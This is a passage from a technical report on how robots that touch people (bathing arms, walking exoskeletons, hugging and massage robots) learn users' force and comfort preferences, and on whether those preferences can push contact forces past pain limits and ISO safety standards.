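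Eight people without visible mobility limitations then lay still while a physical arm wiped ground coffee off their arms and legs. Each tried *PrioriTouch* and the largest-excess rule, and seven of the eight preferred *PrioriTouch*. These are the average ratings out of 5:

| Method | Task performance | Safety | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest excess first | 2.53 | 4.59 | 4.65 |
| *PrioriTouch* | 3.06 | 4.65 | 4.82 |

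The methods differed most clearly in how well the robot cleaned. The published averages and spreads fit 17 ratings per method, which is strange because 17 doesn't divide evenly among eight people. If there were 17, the safety ratings differ by one point on a single rating, and the comfort ratings by three points in total. One participant said that both methods got stuck at first but that *PrioriTouch* did well on its second attempt, after it had updated its ranking. The study is evidence that reordering helps the arm do its task, but it provides little evidence about safety, because participants already felt safe with the simpler rule and the paper gives no measured forces for either method.

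A separate study looked at how people want to give feedback. Eleven people aged 21 to 28 felt the robot's arm on their right arm while sitting in a wheelchair and on their lower abdomen while lying in bed. They either described how the contact felt or asked for a change in newtons, while a researcher secretly stood in for the software. Ten preferred describing the contact, and they found this significantly less demanding, less rushed and less irritating. This is a good reason to accept ordinary speech, but the robot then has to decide how many newtons a phrase like "a bit" means, and *PrioriTouch* does not give a figure.

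### Does anything keep the force below the pain limit?

*PrioriTouch* improves comfort mainly by responding after the robot has exceeded a comfort threshold. In a test with a maze of upright cylinders, each representing a body part, the arm repeatedly pressed too hard, withdrew, changed its ranking and tried again. A person in place of the cylinders would have felt each of those contacts before the robot learned from it. The robot runs the experiments that follow a complaint in simulation, so the person does not feel them, but they still feel the contact that caused the complaint.

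A more serious gap is that the paper doesn't mention any cap on how far users can raise a threshold by requesting more force. The formula sets every starting threshold at or below 70% of the pain limit, but if each small increase added 10 N, five requests would raise the stomach's threshold from 17 to 67 N, above the 60 N pain limit. The bandit's scoring wouldn't prevent this, because the bandit loses points only for exceeding the current threshold, and the simulation would use the raised threshold as well.

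The safety limit in the paper affects only which body part the simulated users complain about and doesn't restrict the robot. A designer could easily cap every threshold at, say, 70% of the pain limit. The measured force could still exceed that cap, because the robot may have no freedom of motion left to enforce a threshold low in the ranking.

Both problems matter most for people who can't feel or report excessive pressure, for example after a spinal cord injury. Participants in the two contact studies had no known mobility limitations, and the survey included people with disabilities but involved no touching.

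Grice and colleagues had tested a controller whose force limits didn't depend on the user's reports. It repeatedly chose the motion that brought the gripper closest to where the user had sent it, subject to limits on the predicted contact forces. One user with severe quadriplegia, who cannot speak, operated the robot from his bed with a head tracker and used it to wipe his face and pull up a blanket. He wrote that he liked the controller as a safety feature because "it hardly presses against me even when I tell it to". He and a second user with a motor impairment both had normal sensation, so they could have noticed if the limits failed. The fabric sensors also didn't measure force in newtons, so it's hard to say how strong the contacts were.

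### Putting the limit outside the ranking

A ranking can't guarantee a limit for every body part, because the robot always meets the highest-ranked objective first and the others only as far as that allows. Sentis and Khatib put the robot's joint limits permanently at the top, which works as long as the robot can respect all of them together. Contact limits for the stomach and shoulder can conflict, as in the 50 N example, and only one can rank first. When they conflict, the robot needs a rule that ends the wiping motion, whatever order the bandit has learned.

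Flacco, De Luca and Khatib (2012) have already separated hard bounds from rankings for the robot's own joints, in *Prioritized Multi-Task Motion Control of Redundant Robots under Hard Joint Constraints*. Their method works through the tasks in order of priority. When a command would take a joint beyond its range, speed or torque bound, the method holds that joint at the bound and uses the remaining joints for the task, so even the highest-ranked task cannot push a joint past its bound.

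A torque bound limits contact force only indirectly. If a joint may add at most 15 newton-metres to the torque that holds the arm up, it can press steadily with 30 N at a contact 50 cm from its axis and 75 N at 20 cm. When the whole arm can touch the person, a bound that is safe near the elbow may be stricter than necessary at the hand.

A separate monitor could compare the force at each sensor with a fixed limit and make the arm withdraw, but it would need time to react. Suppose the arm moves at 5 cm/s into a chest with ISO's stiffness of 25 N/mm, and neither the arm nor the mattress gives. The force rises by 1,250 N per second, so a 0.1-second delay adds 125 N. At 1 cm/s the same delay adds 25 N, and the monitor would have to react at 35 N to keep the force below 60 N. A soft mattress and a compliant arm would make this much easier. *PrioriTouch* has a compliant controller beneath the ranking.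 The controller updates 1,000 times a second and is meant to absorb sudden movements such as muscle spasms. Compliance reduces the force for a given movement but doesn't cap it. An arm that behaves like a spring of 300 N/m presses with 30 N when its target position is 10 cm inside the body and with 90 N when it is 30 cm inside.

*TACTIC* (Madan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes the Cornell group's next controller, which has a fixed force limit but still no formal safety guarantee. The controller samples many possible motions, predicts the contacts each would cause, and penalises those with excessive predicted force. Once a contact has reached the limit, it also changes the samples so that none of them pushes further into that contact. In simulated bed bathing, the robot completed 79.5% of trials but exceeded the limit in an average of 23 time steps. This is unsurprising, since the stricter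 rule starts only when the force is already at the limit. The researchers acknowledge the lack of a guarantee and say that a robot ready for use would also need watchdogs, fallback behaviours and emergency stops.

In their tests on a life-size manikin, the robot succeeded in rolling the manikin onto its side in 12 of 20 attempts and exceeded the limit in an average of 104 time steps. Human experts who controlled the same arm remotely succeeded every time but exceeded the limit in an average of 141 steps. A monitor that ended the task at the first violation would probably have interrupted most of the experts' successful attempts. Before using such a monitor with patients, a designer would have to find out whether the limit was too low for the task or the experts were pressing harder than necessary.

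## Walking exoskeletons: choosing comfortable gaits and safety margins by preference

An exoskeleton is a motorised frame that straps onto the wearer's legs. It stays in contact for the whole session, unlike a bathing robot, which can withdraw its arm after a complaint and try new rankings on a simulated body. Only the wearer knows how a gait feels, so the robot can learn that a gait is uncomfortable only by having someone walk in it.

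The most detailed experiments used Atalante, an exoskeleton that the company Wandercraft built for people with complete paralysis of the legs. Twelve motors move the hips, knees and ankles, and the wearer needs no crutches. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) also measured how much energy wearers used, but the measurements revealed nothing about their preferences, because the motors move the wearer's legs.

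### What the gait generator rules out

The wearer's preferences choose only among gaits that engineers have calculated in advance. Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, describe the calculation as an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{g}\;J(g)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Delta(S\cap Z_g)\subset Z_g,\qquad Wx\le b.$$

Here $g$ describes how the joints move during a step, $J$ is the quantity to minimize, such as the mechanical energy that walking takes, and $x$ is the robot's state. $S$ contains the states in which a foot lands and the joint velocities change abruptly, $\Delta$ gives the state just after landing, and $Z_g$ contains the states that belong to the planned motion. The first constraint requires every landing to lead back into the planned motion, which makes the gait repeat stably as long as the motors follow the plan.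 The second constraint represents physical limits, such as those on step length and foot height.

These constraints do more to prevent falls than to prevent excessive pressure. Tucker and colleagues mention no limit on the force under the straps. However, the gait library restricts each parameter to a fixed range. In the group's largest study, steps were 8 to 18 cm long and 25 to 30 cm wide, and they took 0.85 to 1.15 seconds. The system therefore could not select a step longer than 18 cm, however badly it misjudged someone's preferences.

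### From two walks to a comfort curve

The group's first method, CoSpar, models comfort with a Gaussian process. This statistical model gives every gait an estimated comfort score and an uncertainty, and it assumes that similar gaits feel similar. For step lengths $x$ and $x'$, the assumed correlation between the two scores is

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\Big),$$

with $\ell$ set to 3 cm. Scores for steps 1 cm apart have a correlation of 0.95, and scores for steps 5 cm apart have a correlation of 0.25.

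Suppose the wearer first says that a 12 cm step feels better than a 17 cm one. The most probable comfort curve then rises at 12 cm and falls by the same amount at 17 cm. If that amount is 1, the estimate rises by 0.71 at 13 cm, falls by 0.71 at 16 cm, and stays the same at 14.5 cm. Because one answer also informs the estimates for gaits the wearer has not tried, 20 or 30 trials can be enough. However, a gait that feels very different from its neighbours will at first get a score much like theirs.

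CoSpar chooses the next gait by drawing a comfort curve at random from those that fit the wearer's answers so far, favouring the more probable ones. The wearer then tries the gait with the highest comfort on that curve. The curves differ widely at first, so the trials cover a wide range of gaits, but as the curves come to agree, the trials cluster around gaits the wearer likes. The wearer can also ask for a longer or shorter step, which counts as preferring the requested gait to the one just tried.

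CoSpar doesn't forbid any gait in the library. It avoids bad gaits only because they rarely score highest. If the model overrates a gait, CoSpar soon tries it, and the wearer has to feel the bad gait before their answer corrects the score. The simulated feeding robot had no such correction because it maximised a frozen reward.

Three able-bodied people each completed 20 trials with a choice of 15 step lengths. They then walked with the step lengths that the model scored highest, lowest and in between, without knowing which was which. All three ranked them as the model predicted. This had a 1 in 216 chance of happening at random, but telling the best gait from the worst is an easy test.

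Six parameters with ten values each would give a million gaits, too many to re-score after every trial. LineCoSpar, introduced in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), therefore considers only the gaits along a random line through the current favourite, plus those that already have feedback. Six able-bodied people who had never worn an exoskeleton completed 30 trials each, starting and stopping every walk themselves. Each then compared the predicted favourite with four random gaits. They chose the predicted favourite in 20 of the 24 comparisons. Four people chose it every time, one chose it three times and one only once. Four comparisons per person are too few to show whether the method failed for the last participant or that person answered inconsistently.

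The same study gives a reason not to use one comfort model for everyone. The researchers fitted a formula based on balance and movement to five people's preferences and tested it on the sixth. For one participant, who preferred gaits closer to static balance, it correctly predicted only 12.5% of the choices, far worse than guessing.

### Avoiding gaits that will probably feel bad

A search for one favourite gait soon concentrates on comfortable ones. In *ROIAL*, Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020) instead wanted to map a person's preferences across the whole range of gaits, which could have exposed wearers to bad ones repeatedly. They therefore also asked wearers to rate each gait as very bad, bad, neutral or good. "Very bad" meant that the gait felt unsafe, or so uncomfortable that the wearer never wanted to repeat it.

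The researchers place a threshold $b_1$ on the comfort scale, below which a gait counts as very bad. The robot considers a gait $a$ only if

$$\hat f(a)+\lambda\,\hat\sigma(a)>b_1,$$

where $\hat f$ is the estimated comfort, $\hat\sigma$ is the uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the degree of caution. The model treats its uncertainty as normally distributed, so the rule is equivalent to accepting a gait when its probability of falling below the threshold is less than $\Phi(\lambda)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Cosner and colleagues used the same rule for their four-legged robot. The values of $\lambda$ translate as follows:

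| $\lambda$ | Use | Highest accepted probability of a very bad or unsafe result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | ROIAL on the exoskeleton | 67% |
| −0.45 | ROIAL in simulation | 33% |
| −0.5 | Four-legged robot | 31% |
| −2.33 | None (for comparison) | 1% |

These are upper bounds, and most of the gaits that the robot tries will have a lower probability. Still, on the exoskeleton the rule could accept a gait with a predicted probability of more than one half of being very bad. Li and colleagues chose this deliberately, arguing that methods that treat every unsafe trial as a catastrophe become too cautious and that wearers can tolerate an occasional bad gait. In their simulations, however, the setting of −0.45 led to fewer bad trials and predicted preferences among the remaining gaits about as well as an unrestricted search, so more caution might have reduced accuracy only slightly.

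Even a strict version would not be a hard limit. With a 1% risk in each of 30 trials, the chance of at least one very bad gait is 26%. The 1% also comes from the model, which could be wrong about how quickly comfort changes from one gait to the next. Such a rule is reasonable for discomfort that ends when the wearer stops walking. A joint angle or force that could injure someone needs a bound that holds at every step, whatever the comfort model predicts.

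Three people without disabilities tested ROIAL on a set of 1,750 gaits that differed in step length, step duration and two pelvis angles. Each had 30 training trials, which covered less than 2% of the gaits, and then 10 validation trials. Most predictions were within one category of the wearer's rating. This is weak evidence, because a system that always predicted "neutral" would be within one category unless the wearer called a gait very bad. To spare the wearers, the researchers also left out gaits that the model predicted to be very bad, so the test couldn't show how many of those gaits were acceptable.

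All three participants disliked gaits with the smallest pelvis angles but disagreed about step length and duration. Li and colleagues note that the ratings were noisy and that firm conclusions require tests with people who have paraplegia. These users may have little feeling in their legs, so a strap could damage their skin even if they rated the gait as comfortable.

### Fewer trials and fixed torque bounds

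Most of the newer studies use lighter exoskeletons that add torque to the wearer's own walking. In *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons using sample efficient active learning*, wearers chose the learned settings over random ones 88% of the time after fewer than 50 comparisons. *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025) used only 12 comparisons.

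Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, tuned six parameters of a hip exoskeleton's torque curve with 20 comparisons. Five healthy people completed the comparisons at three walking speeds and then chose the optimised curve over a random one 90.7% of the time. They were less consistent when the two curves were similar.

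This system also has a stricter boundary than ROIAL. The researchers set a safe range for each parameter by hand, and the software moves any proposal outside the range back to its edge, so no series of answers can request more torque than the range allows. The actual torque on the leg may still differ from the request. The researchers prove that it converges to the requested torque, but the proof assumes that the torque between exoskeleton and wearer barely changes, and in walking it changes throughout every step.

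Limiting an exoskeleton's joint torque, like limiting a bathing robot's, limits pressure on the body only indirectly. If the thigh cuff slips closer to the hip joint, the same torque presses the cuff harder against the leg.

In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had eleven people use a thumbstick to adjust four timings of a hip exoskeleton. The peak torque was fixed at 12 newton-metres, so wearers could not raise it. They found a setting they liked in 10.9 minutes on average, and walking with it took 16.6% less energy than walking with the motors producing no torque. In 97.5% of adjustments they changed only one timing, and a wearer who tunes this way can avoid sudden large changes. However, participants reported feeling less in control of their movements with assistance than without it, with average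 scores of 0.49 and 0.80 out of 1.

A setting that someone likes at one speed may be wrong at another. Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, studied this with nine healthy adults, using an ankle exoskeleton at three walking speeds and an elbow exoskeleton with different loads and amounts of prior exercise. At higher speeds, people tended to prefer more ankle torque, with an earlier peak. Preferences under similar conditions were usually more alike, so the researchers built a model that uses answers from one condition to help estimate preferences in others. With five trials per speed, its ankle estimates correlated at 0.72 with those based on all the data, compared with 0.64 when each speed had its own model.

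In simulations where preferences changed abruptly between conditions, sharing information between them made the estimates worse. If the model is only used to suggest comfortable settings, this would lead to a poor suggestion. But if a designer used it to set a comfort threshold, the threshold could allow high torque at a speed where the wearer doesn't tolerate it, because they tolerated it at another speed. Baek and colleagues fixed the torque ranges beforehand, which limits the size of such an error.

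Comparisons can also mislead because people get used to the machine. In the pilot study *The impact of gait pattern personalization on the perception of rigid robotic guidance*, healthy participants rated personalised, standard and random gaits similarly. They generally found the last gait they tried more comfortable than the first, whatever the order. A system that compares each gait with the previous one could record this adaptation as a preference.

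The most comfortable assistance is not always the most useful. In *Balancing Biomechanics and Preference in Assistive Device Tuning via Metric-Regularized Optimization*, Choe et al. (2026) measured a conflict between preference and biomechanical benefit in nine stroke survivors wearing a device that stimulates the ankle muscles. *Multi-Objective Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization of a Lower-Limb Exoskeleton* (2026) therefore treats comfort and energy use as separate objectives.

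All of these systems adjust only a few parameters. According to the survey *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance* (2026), few researchers have used preferences to train complex exoskeleton policies, mainly because comparisons take a lot of effort to collect and it is hard to test two kinds of assistance in the same state. A neural network that chose the torque at every moment would have far more ways to exploit errors in a comfort model than a search over six bounded parameters.

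### Letting preferences set the safety margin

So far, preferences have been used to choose among gaits or torque curves within fixed bounds. Prabhakar and Billard (2022) argue in *User-specific, Adaptable Safety Controllers Facilitate User Adoption in Human-Robot Collaboration* that the safety controller itself should adapt to each person's safety preferences. Majd and Soltani-Zarrin (2025) address learned safety preferences in *Robot Behavior Adaptation in Physical Human-Robot Interactions Based on Learned Safety Preferences*.

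Cosner and colleagues' experiments show in detail what such a choice does to a guarantee, although they involved no contact with people. Their four-legged robot walked between obstacles, and its barrier function $h$ measured roughly the remaining distance in metres. The filter required each velocity command $v$ to satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\;\ge\;-\alpha h+\varphi\,\lVert L_gh\rVert^2+a+b\,\lVert v\rVert,$$

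where $L_gh$ is the effect of a command on $h$. The basic filter from the start of this report has only the first term on the right. The term with $\varphi$ adds a margin for the robot's legs not following the command exactly. The terms with $a$ and $b$ add a margin for errors in the measured positions of obstacles, and the one with $b$ grows with speed. User feedback determined all four parameters.

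Cosner and colleagues prove that the robot may cross the boundary only by a limited amount:

$$h\ge-\frac{\delta^2}{4\alpha\varphi},$$

where $\delta$ is the largest error in following commands. Doubling this error quadruples the permitted violation, and halving $\varphi$ doubles it. The proof assumes a known maximum error in the obstacle positions, smooth enough equations, a command that satisfies the filter in every situation, and values of $a$ and $b$ no lower than certain worst-case minimums.

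The next table shows the experimental settings. The last column applies the formula with $\delta=1$, the value the researchers used in their plot, and is valid only where the assumptions hold.

| Setting | $\alpha$ | $\varphi$ | $a$ | $b$ | Permitted violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case estimate | 2 | 0.5 | 0.065 | 0.485 | 0.25 |
| Preferred in simulation | 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.14 |
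| Preferred indoors | 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Preferred outdoors | 5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

With the worst-case setting, the simulated robot stayed safe but made no progress towards its goal. The search used 90 runs in simulation, 21 indoors and 9 outdoors, and found settings that let the robot reach its goal, with minor violations in simulation. The permitted violation grew almost fivefold from the indoor runs to the outdoor ones. A user who judges the robot by watching it can't see this change directly, because the weaker guarantee matters only when the robot follows its commands badly.

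The chosen settings also don't meet the theorem's conditions. The search capped $b$ at 0.05, about a tenth of the worst-case estimate. The higher values of $a$ may make up for this. At the robot's top permitted speed, the worst-case setting adds a margin of about 0.31 for measurement error, and the indoor setting adds 0.40. But the minimum for $a$ rises with $\alpha$, so this comparison isn't a proof. Cosner and colleagues tolerated unsafe labels because any setting with all four parameters above zero retains some robustness, but their search also included zeros, and the preferred indoor setting has one. Sometimes no command satisfied the filter, and the researchers labelled those cases unsafe and relied on the robot's speed limits.

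To apply this to an exoskeleton, a designer could let $h$ measure the distance to a joint's limit or to a maximum strap force. To keep the guarantee, the designer would calculate the minimums for $a$ and $b$ at every value of $\alpha$ and $\varphi$ on offer, and remove the combinations that fall short. The wearer could then choose how early the exoskeleton slows down near the limit, but none of the wearer's answers could remove the margin for measurement error. This only works if some of the remaining combinations let the wearer walk normally. If none do, better sensors might help more than better preference data, because they lower the minimums.

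## Massage and hugging robots: when people want more force

People want pressure from a massage or a hug. They may ask for more of it, and the force they prefer can then reach the hard limit. A bathing or dressing robot, by contrast, presses on people because the task requires it, and most of them would be happy with less.

### How tightly people want a robot to hug them

HuggieBot is the most thoroughly tested hugging robot. For the first version, described in *Softness, Warmth, and Responsiveness Improve Robot Hugs* (2018), Block and Kuchenbecker padded and heated a large two-armed research robot and had 30 people hug it twelve times each. They placed the robot's arms around each person by hand and saved that position as the "just right" hug. For the "too tight" hug, they closed each arm about 3 degrees further at the shoulder and 11 at the elbow. For the "too loose" hug, the arms went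 around the person without touching.

Block and Kuchenbecker expected people to like the middle setting best, but tightness made no significant difference to any of the five ratings, which included comfort and safety. IEEE Spectrum's *The Importance of Teaching Robots to Hug* reported that people liked "really tight hugs" best. The evidence for this is a handful of spoken comments. Block and Kuchenbecker concluded that their tightest setting had been about right, because they had kept it mild for safety. The data don't reach the force at which comfort would start to fall, as in the invented example where nobody felt more than 20 N.

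The second version has slim padded arms and an inflated torso. Each arm joint closes until its torque reaches a threshold, 10 newton-metres at the shoulder and 5 at the elbow, so the hug adapts to the person's size. *The Six Hug Commandments* (Block, Christen and colleagues, 2021) doesn't report contact forces, but 10 newton-metres at the shoulder corresponds to 20 N if the arm touches the back 50 cm from the joint. The 32 participants found these hugs more natural and enjoyable than hugs of a fixed size, and rated the robot as very safe in both cases.

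The same participants then held still, rubbed, patted or squeezed the robot, and an experimenter chose how it responded. Block, Seifi and colleagues (2022), in *In the Arms of a Robot*, found that on average people liked it best when the robot squeezed them, whatever they had done. Only two of the 32 rated the quality of the squeeze below neutral, and some found it too short.

A robot that simply maximised these ratings would do nothing but squeeze. For HuggieBot 3.0, Block and colleagues instead made the robot choose response $g$ with probability

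$$p_g=\frac{\max(r_g-5,\,0)^3}{\sum_i \max(r_i-5,\,0)^3},$$

where $r_g$ is the average rating of that response on a scale from 0 to 10, and 5 is neutral. Three responses rated 8, 7 and 6 would get probabilities of 75%, 22% and 3%. With the real ratings, the robot answers a squeeze with a squeeze 81% of the time, and squeezes 57% of the time when it acts on its own initiative. The variety suits users, 20 of whom had said that a robot that always copied them felt too mechanical.

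This rule sets how often the robot squeezes but not how hard. The strength of a squeeze came from closing each elbow by a fixed 5 degrees, which moves the wrist inwards by about 2.6 cm on a 30 cm forearm. After the arms were made to fit better for HuggieBot 3.0, the same movement was too tight for many users, so the researchers reduced it to 3 degrees. Limiting the movement doesn't limit the force, because the force also depends on how snugly the arms already fit.

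Block's dissertation, *HuggieBot*, covers six user studies and also concludes that people enjoy being squeezed. But the studies compared a firm squeeze with a looser one or none, not with a much firmer one, so they don't show that people want a hug anywhere near the industrial limits.

### Being able to end the hug

In the 2018 study, the robot let go after one second, as soon as the user pressed a sensor on its back, or five seconds after the press. People rated the one-second hugs worst. They did not rate late release significantly lower than prompt release, but 26 of the 30 participants asked during a long hug whether the robot was working or remarked that it wasn't letting go. A reward learned only from the ratings would barely have penalized the robot for letting go late.

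Block and Kuchenbecker originally put the touch sensor on the robot's chest. They moved it to the back partly because someone in a tight hug might be unable to pull away from the chest, so the robot would not detect that they wanted to leave. Block and colleagues describe a similar case with another team's robot, in which a user hugged the air without touching the robot. The robot received no signal to let go, and an experimenter had to free the user.

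HuggieBot 2.0 and 3.0 open their arms when the user's hands leave the robot's back or when the user leans back hard enough. During gestures such as squeezes, users originally had to lean back hard enough to produce a torque of 60 newton-metres (Nm) at a joint, and test users complained about the effort. The researchers lowered the threshold to 40 Nm during gestures and 20 Nm at other times. For a push 50 cm from the joint, the three thresholds correspond to forces of 120, 80 and 40 N, and even the lowered ones may be too much for a weak person.

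HuggieBot 3.0 still cannot release a user partway through a squeeze of fixed length, because its software finishes the movement before responding to a release request. The squeeze lasts only about two seconds, but the robot presses hardest during that time.

### What massage robots do with a chosen force

Therapists treat back pain by pressing on tender points in the muscles. *Using a Robot to Treat Non-specific Low Back Pain* (Marín-Méndez, Marín-Novoa and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons for using a robot instead: therapists' technique is hard to standardise, and the repetitive work injures them.

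A massage robot usually aims for a preset force. The robot in *Enabling Massage Actions* (2022) has four techniques. To press, it lowers its tip gently, increases the force to the set value, and holds it there. To roll or push, it starts the same way, then moves the tip across the skin at constant force. To tap, it lowers the tip quickly until it reaches the set force.

Tapping makes the force harder to control. At ISO's stiffness value for the back, 35 N/mm, a tip moving at 5 cm/s adds about 18 N every hundredth of a second, so the force goes well past the chosen value if the robot reacts slightly late. Sliding causes smaller errors. *Variable Impedance Control for Force Tracking in Multi-Mode Robotic Back Massage* cites overshoots of up to 5 N in earlier systems when the massage head moved from the soft waist to the bone beside the spine. The highest force a user can select must therefore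 be below the hard limit by at least the likely overshoot.

The clearest published data on force and comfort come from WAO-1, a robot that massages the muscles of the jaw and temples. The review *Selective Effects of Manual Massage and Foam Rolling on Perceived Recovery* summarises four experiments with it, at forces between 1 and 15 N. In one, 29 healthy people and 26 people with jaw-joint disorders received a ten-minute massage at 1–2 N, 6–8 N, 10 N or a range of 6–10 N. Comfort increased at every force, but participants also found it easier to open their mouths only at 6–10 N. Someone might choose a firmer massage for that benefit even if a lighter one were just as comfortable.

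Commercial robots press harder than research robots, but their makers publish less information about them. According to the gadget site Robotic Gizmos, the massage robot EMMA has a force limit of 100 N.

Aescape, an American company, sells a massage table with two robotic arms. ASME's *AI and Robotic Massage, Delivered On-Demand* explains that Aescape's engineers used hand sensors to record the movements and pressure of professional therapists, and that the arms adjust their pressure to the body's curves, the stiffness of the tissue and the user's feedback. The user lies face down and uses a screen to change the pressure. Aescape's *Massage Reimagined* lists a pause function and a separate emergency stop. When the user presses the red stop button, the arms move away.

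Neither that page nor the company's safety article, *Is It Safe to Get a Massage From a Robot?*, gives a maximum force. Eric Litman, the company's founder, told Fortune that the arms are strong enough for a great massage but not strong enough to hurt anyone. That can't be true for everyone, because a pressure that one person finds pleasantly firm is painful for another. If it were true, the arms' weakness would be an excellent safeguard, since no software fault or user request could make them press hard enough to hurt.

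Aescape also cites more than 10,000 test sessions but doesn't say how many led to complaints or injuries. Even if none did, the true injury rate could still be about 3 in 10,000 sessions. The sessions would also be weak evidence of safety for frail people unless many of them took part.

### Comparison with the factory limits

The next table compares these forces with ISO's limits for sustained contact. It also includes measurements from *Characterizing the comfort limits of forces applied to the shoulders*, a study for designers of exosuits, which are soft garments that assist movement by pulling on the body. The HuggieBot figure is the estimate from joint torque, and the EMMA figure assumes the robot presses on the back.

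| Contact | Force | ISO limit | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAO-1 on the face | Up to 15 N | 65 N | 23% |
| HuggieBot 2.0, one arm on the back | About 20 N | 210 N | 10% |
| EMMA on the back | Up to 100 N | 210 N | 48% |
| Exosuit on the shoulders, average comfort limit | 621 N | 210 N | 296% |
| Exosuit on the lower leg, average comfort limit | 702 N | 130 N | 540% |

The robots stay well within the limits, but the exosuit study shows that people can be comfortable far above them. Even the least tolerant participant accepted 260 N on the shoulders and 365 N on the lower leg. Some participants reached the highest force the study allowed, so the true averages may be higher. An exosuit spreads its load over wide straps and sleeves, and much of the pull runs along the body instead of into it, so these figures can't serve as limits for a massage tip. The study also measured the force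 people would tolerate, which may be more than they would choose.

Contact area explains much of the difference. DGUV (2019) combines the pressure and force limits into a curve on which the permitted force rises with contact area until it reaches the force limit. For the lower back, the limits are 210 N/cm² and 210 N, so the permitted force stops rising at 1 cm². A padded forearm that covers 100 cm² of someone's back and a thumb-sized tip that covers 2 cm² may therefore each press with up to 210 N, although the forearm's pressure is then one fiftieth of the tip's.

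Hugs run into the same rule. The children's hugs mentioned at the start of this report come from a study that *Soft is Safe* (2025) describes, in which 28 children aged 4 to 10 hugged a doll fitted with pressure sensors. The highest reading was about 1.8 N/cm², less than 2% of ISO's pressure limit for the chest. But if that pressure extended over 77 cm², roughly the area of a palm, the total would be 140 N, the whole force limit for the chest. A firm human hug might therefore break the factory rule without hurting anyone. (The doll measured how hard children hug, which may differ from how hard they like to be hugged.)

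ISO's limits are too lenient for small contacts. The pressure limit for the lower back allows a force of 100 N through any tip larger than about half a square centimetre. *The Effect of Massage Force on Relieving Nonspecific Low Back Pain* reports a trial in which a therapist massaged 56 patients with a force-sensing tool. The patients' pain thresholds averaged about 54 N/cm² before treatment. If those thresholds followed a normal distribution, 100 N through a 2 cm² tip would hurt about four in ten of the patients. This is only a rough estimate, because different probes give different thresholds.

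A single force limit for the whole body also works badly. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, 40 men first felt pain at an average of 24 N on the most sensitive of 29 body parts and 107 N on the least sensitive. The most they could bear, on average, ranged from 90 to 430 N. EMMA's limit of 100 N is below the average pain threshold for the least sensitive part, but above what the men could bear on average on the most sensitive part.

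### Why wanted contact needs different limits

The factory limits are for unplanned contact. A worker who bumps into a robot may be off balance and has no chance to stop the robot first. Someone on a massage table expects the pressure, feels it build slowly and can ask for less. One reason to limit the force of large, soft contacts is that they can knock a standing person over, which doesn't apply to someone lying down. They can still damage deeper tissue, though, and a heavy load on the ribs of someone lying face down could also make breathing harder.

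Repetition is a reason for lower limits. A worker might experience one collision in a shift, while a massage robot that taps twice a second for ten minutes delivers 1,200 impacts. The pain tests behind the ISO pressure limits don't show how that many impacts affect a muscle. A massage robot may therefore need a higher limit than a factory robot for a slow press with a broad pad, and a lower one for repeated blows with a narrow tip.

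### The standards for service and rehabilitation robots

ISO has a separate standard for robots that assist people outside industry, ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots*. The 2014 edition concentrates on mobile servants, robots that physically assist a person, and robots that carry people. A massage robot doesn't fit neatly into any of these types. BSI, the British standards body, publishes a companion guide, ISO/TR 23482-2, which extends the approach to all service robots and includes guidance for manufacturers with little experience of risk assessment.

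Under the 2014 edition, the manufacturer assesses the risks and then reduces them through inherently safe design, protective measures and information for users. For a massage robot, these could be weak arms, a stop button and a list of people who should not use it. The edition has no table of permitted forces for each body part like the one for factory robots.

A second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting formal approval in June 2026. It covers personal and commercial service robots, so a massage robot in a gym or hotel would fit its scope much better than that of the 2014 edition. According to ISO's summary, the new safety requirements take physical contact into account, but the summary doesn't mention numerical force limits. Neither edition covers medical robots.

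Rehabilitation robots have their own standard, IEC 80601-2-78, which the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in 2019. It belongs to a family of standards for medical electrical equipment that require manufacturers to identify the risks to patients and justify how they control them. It has no general table of comfortable or permitted contact forces either. It covers robots that train, assess or support a patient's movement, so a massage robot may fall outside it even if the maker sells it as a medical device.

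Rehabilitation companies also control risk by excluding patients. Hocoma, which makes a robotic arm support called ArmeoPower, lists conditions that rule out its use, including fragility fractures due to osteoporosis, an unstable shoulder and permanently stiffened joints. According to Hocoma's *Legal notes*, the physician in charge decides whether the therapy is suitable. A spa customer who starts a robot massage by tapping a screen may get no medical assessment.

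The standards set no maximum force for massage robots, so the maker has to choose one and defend it. ISO's limits for factory robots don't apply to massage, so they don't justify either granting or refusing a user's request for more force than they allow.

### Should users be able to choose more force?

One argument for letting people choose more force is that adults already book firm massages from human therapists and accept some pain in return for a benefit they expect. They can also feel the result immediately, which the robot's designer can't, and people differ so much that any fixed setting will be too hard for some and useless to others. The exosuit measurements also show that a limit designed for accidents can forbid forces that every participant found comfortable.

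This argument relies on the user's sensation to warn of harm, so it fails for people with reduced sensation, as it does with bathing robots and exoskeletons. It also fails for people with weak bones, because someone with osteoporosis might enjoy a firm massage until a rib breaks. These users need a lower maximum force, and the robot has to get information about their condition from a questionnaire or a clinician, since their feedback during the massage won't reveal it.

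A bruise may appear hours after the user has given the session the top rating. If the robot learns only from ratings given during or just after a massage, it will treat the pressure that caused the bruise as a success and use it again. Asking about bruises the next day would help, though the answer wouldn't identify which of several hundred presses was too hard. For a new user, a designer could also keep the maximum force fixed until the first next-day answer arrives.

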